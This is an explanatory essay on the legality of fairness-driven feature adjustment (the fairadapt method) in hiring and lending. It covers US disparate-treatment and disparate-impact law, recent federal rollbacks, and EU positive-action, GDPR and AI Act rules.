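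The Employment Service's method replaced a score x with F₁(x), its percentile within the person's own group. Rank matching then converts that percentile to F₀⁻¹(F₁(x)), the baseline group's score at the same percentile. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and average 40 in one group and 50 in the baseline group. Someone from the first group who scored 45 is at the 69th percentile, the same as a baseline applicant who scored 55. The Employment Service would have reported 69 for both, and rank matching gives both a score of 55. Since F₀⁻¹ never reverses the order of two percentiles, the two methods rank applicants identically and an employer would hire the same people.

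Fairadapt can also rank each person only among members of their group with the same education. This narrows the comparison group, but the group still depends on race. The ban has no exception for biased tests. It also rules out the separate thresholds proposed by Hardt and colleagues when the scores come from an employment test.

The ban may not cover every feature. Years of education and previous salary are not obviously test results, although a hiring model's final score might be. An employer who adjusted only those features would still face the general prohibition on disparate treatment.

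One appeals court has accepted different standards for men and women. The FBI required male trainees to do 30 push-ups and female trainees 14, and a man who managed 29 sued, partly under the 1991 ban. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), the court held that an employer may set different requirements for each sex if they reflect physiological differences and both sexes need the same level of fitness to meet them. A defender of fairadapt could argue that a lender using adjusted salaries likewise requires the same achievement from both sexes. But the lender's argument is that employers underpay women, which is not a physiological difference, and the decision does not support adjusting by race.

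### Acting on race to avoid a disparate-impact claim

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) is the leading case on employers who risk disparate-treatment liability by trying to avoid disparate-impact liability. White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, had done much better than Black firefighters in promotion exams. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit, and some of the successful candidates sued. The Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four. It held that discarding the results because of race was disparate treatment, which the city could justify only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. A large gap in results was not enough, because the exams could still have been job related.

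The majority reasoned that if an employer may not rescore a test by race, it may not go further and discard the test to improve the racial balance, unless it has such evidence. Adjusting test scores by race is the rescoring that the majority treated as already forbidden, so even strong evidence might not make it lawful.

However, the *Ricci* majority also said that employers may consider fairness to all groups while designing a test. Legal scholars disagree about what this means for algorithms. Kroll and colleagues (*Accountable Algorithms*, 2017) read *Ricci* as a reason to build fairness in from the start, because changing an algorithm after seeing its results could be disparate treatment. Kim (*Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, 2017) replies that an employer may audit an algorithm and change it for future applicants, who have not yet earned anything under the old version. Bent (*Is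 Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, 2020) goes further, concluding that statutes and the Constitution leave room for race-aware design.

All three works predate the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions. The decision probably leaves less room for race-based adjustment than Bent described. Public bodies face an especially demanding test. A court that reduced the recorded prior offences of non-white defendants, as fairadapt does with the COMPAS data, would have to show that this racial classification was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

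### What a lender may ask and consider

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination by sex, race and several other characteristics in any aspect of a credit transaction. Regulation B, which implements the act, generally forbids lenders from asking for an applicant's sex or race, or considering either in a decision. Its exceptions include collecting data to monitor mortgage lending and to test a lender's own compliance. Fairadapt needs the protected attribute for every new applicant, so a lender using it would usually break these rules before adjusting any features.

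Special purpose credit programmes were once a possible way around the ban. They let a lender extend credit to people who would otherwise probably be refused or get worse terms, and the lender could define the group by sex or race. A lender might have tried to present feature adjustment as such a programme. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) largely ended this option with a rule issued on 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. For-profit lenders can no longer define these programmes by race, colour, national origin or sex, according to the National Consumer Law Center's analysis, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. The limits on what lenders may ask applicants remain in place.

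### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Federal pressure to reduce group disparities has also weakened. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", in the words quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Several agencies have since acted on it:

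- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) stopped investigations based on disparate impact, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* describes.
- The CFPB's April 2026 rule removed disparate impact from Regulation B. The bureau now holds that ECOA does not recognise this kind of liability, according to its own summary in CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*.
- In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact under Title VII was unconstitutional. It would keep disparate impact mainly as a way to "smoke out intentional discrimination", a phrase quoted in CWC's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* (2026).
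- In July 2026 the EEOC withdrew its guidance on voluntary affirmative action, as reported in National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidance for Employers* (2026).
- The EEOC also plans to withdraw its guidelines on employee selection, the source of the 80% rule that Feldman and colleagues designed their method to meet. Ogletree Deakins reports that the official agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

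None of these steps repeals a statute. Crowell & Moring point out that the Justice Department's opinion lacks the force of law, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII. Mortgage applicants can bring such claims under the Fair Housing Act, following a 2015 Supreme Court decision. The National Fair Housing Alliance is challenging the CFPB's rule in a suit filed in Washington, and *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports another challenge to the rule, filed in Massachusetts on 29 October.

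Some states are moving in the opposite direction. New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025 that covers employment and home lending. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes the industry's objection that the surest way to comply is to make race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids. No judge had ruled on that argument by early September 2026. Later that month, fourteen state attorneys general said in new guidance that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

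The federal retreat from disparate-impact liability makes feature adjustment riskier. Under *Ricci*, an employer can justify a race-conscious step only by showing that it would otherwise face disparate-impact liability. This becomes harder to show as that liability narrows. If courts accept the CFPB's reading of ECOA, a lender offering car loans or credit cards could not justify an adjustment by citing disparate-impact liability under that act, because there would be none.

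### Positive action in the European Union

EU law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination but gives more weight to substantive equality. Formal equality means treating people in the same situation alike, whatever their sex or ethnicity. Substantive equality takes account of unequal starting points and may call for different treatment. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) argues that EU law aims at substantive equality, and that fairness measures which take existing disparities for granted therefore fit it poorly. On that view, the aim of fairadapt is closer to the law's aim than that of equalized odds.

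A good purpose doesn't make every method lawful, and the EU's Court of Justice has set limits on positive action in public employment:

- In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men where women were underrepresented.
- In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the employer also had to consider reasons specific to the individual man.
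- In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that preferred a sufficiently qualified woman even to a better-qualified man.

Feature adjustment could easily exceed these limits. For example, suppose a woman earns 45 thousand and a man earns 50 thousand, both with 15 years of education. Her adjusted salary is 52 thousand, so she moves ahead of him automatically, without anyone considering his circumstances. The court has not decided whether to judge applicants by their original or adjusted records. If it used the original records, this case would resemble *Abrahamsson*. If it accepted the adjusted record as the proper measure of her qualifications, she would be the better applicant and would need no preference.

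For credit, a 2004 EU directive on goods and services lets member states adopt measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to sex. The directive gives this permission only to states, so a private lender needs a national law that extends it to businesses. Germany's general equality act does this for suitable and appropriate measures.

The closest decision on credit scoring comes from Finland, where a national tribunal found in 2018 that a lender had discriminated against a man. His score was lower partly because of his sex, and he would have got credit if he had been a woman. The lender used sex to predict default, not to correct a disadvantage, so a lender using fairadapt could try to argue that its case is different.

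### Sensitive data and the AI Act

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin. Sex is not on its list of specially protected data, so a lender may record it under the ordinary rules. Discrimination law is therefore the main obstacle to adjusting features by sex, while adjusting them by ethnicity also requires an exception to the GDPR's prohibition.

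The EU has recently widened one such exception. The AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems, the companies that develop them, to process sensitive data for detecting and correcting bias. A new Article 4a, inserted by the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extends this to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the conditions include the following:

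- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- Nobody outside the organisation gets access to the sensitive data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that is earlier.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

These conditions suit a one-off audit or a correction during training better than live adjustment, which requires every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as the lender uses the model. The lender could delete each entry after the decision and argue that it had then corrected the bias for that person, but no court has said whether this is enough. Article 4a covers only permission to process data, so a lender that satisfies every condition could still be discriminating when it changes the decision.

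The GDPR also limits automated decisions, which may use ethnic data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The recitals to the 2026 amendment describe bias correction as a substantial public interest. A lender could cite them to defend using ethnic data for this purpose, but they do not clearly settle whether it is lawful.

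The main duties for high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring and hiring, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). A separate proposal would amend the GDPR, but member states were still negotiating the proposal's wording in February 2026 (Council of the European Union, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII*, 2026).

### Correcting a record or favouring a group?

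Bothmann and colleagues argue that excluding a protected attribute and its effects from a decision is different from using the attribute to favor a group. Feature adjustment is meant to exclude the attribute and its effects, but to a rejected man it looks like favoring women.

An adjustment is easiest to defend as a correction when the recorded value is wrong. If supervisors give women lower ratings for identical work, raising those ratings makes the record more accurate. Even then, an employer needs good evidence of the error. Virginia Commonwealth University used a regression to conclude that it underpaid female professors, and gave raises only to women. Male professors sued, and in 1996 an appeals court let their case proceed because the regression had left out important influences on pay, including performance. A lender whose causal graph omits something important could be challenged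 on the same grounds.

Adjustment is harder to defend as compensation for a past wrong, because the record may be accurate. The woman does earn 45 thousand, and the lender is correcting for what other people did to her. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* justifies equal outcome rates by presuming that historical discrimination and biased data collection explain the whole difference between groups. Courts are unlikely to presume this. The US Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to accept general discrimination in society as a justification for racial preferences by public bodies.

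One objection to adjustment is that it treats individuals unequally. Two women with the same education and salary get the same increase, even if one was underpaid for years and the other never was. A man whom poverty held back gets nothing. In 1978 the Supreme Court relied on a similar point when it stopped a Los Angeles employer from charging women more for their pensions. Women live longer than men on average, but Title VII protects individuals, and many women don't live as long as the average man. Fairadapt likewise applies a fact about groups to people for whom it may be false. This objection seems decisive under current American law, but it is weaker as a moral argument because leaving every record alone also harms people whom discrimination held back.

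### Auditing, training and live decisions

The legal risk depends heavily on where a decision-maker uses the adjusted features:

| Use | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing a model | Lowest risk, if the organisation may hold the data | Lowest risk; ethnic data need an exception such as Article 4a |
| Adjusting training data only | Unsettled | Unsettled, but easier to defend than live adjustment |
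| Adjusting live applicants | Probably unlawful for ordinary employers and lenders | Needs a valid positive-action measure, and an exception for ethnic data |

In an audit, the lender compares a model's predictions for actual and adjusted records but doesn't use the adjusted records to make any decisions. According to Law and the Workplace, US employers may still collect and analyse demographic data for purposes such as assessing legal risk, though they should do so carefully.

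Fairadapt adjusts new applicants' records as well as the training data. A lender that adjusted only the training data would avoid changing any applicant's record, but much of the gap in approvals would remain. The reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues can narrow that gap without the lender asking applicants their sex. It could still be a problem under the CFPB's new commentary, which treats neutral criteria as discriminatory if they serve as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" by protected characteristics. No court seems to have decided whether a fairness penalty in a training objective counts as such an intention.

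A cautious lender could use fairadapt to find out which features carry most of the effect of sex, then look for replacements that predict repayment equally well and use them for every applicant. If previous salary were the main one, for example, the lender could test whether a record of paying rent on time predicts repayment as well. *Ricci* leaves some doubt about whether a lender may lawfully choose features with group results in mind, but this approach would not change any applicant's record because of her sex.
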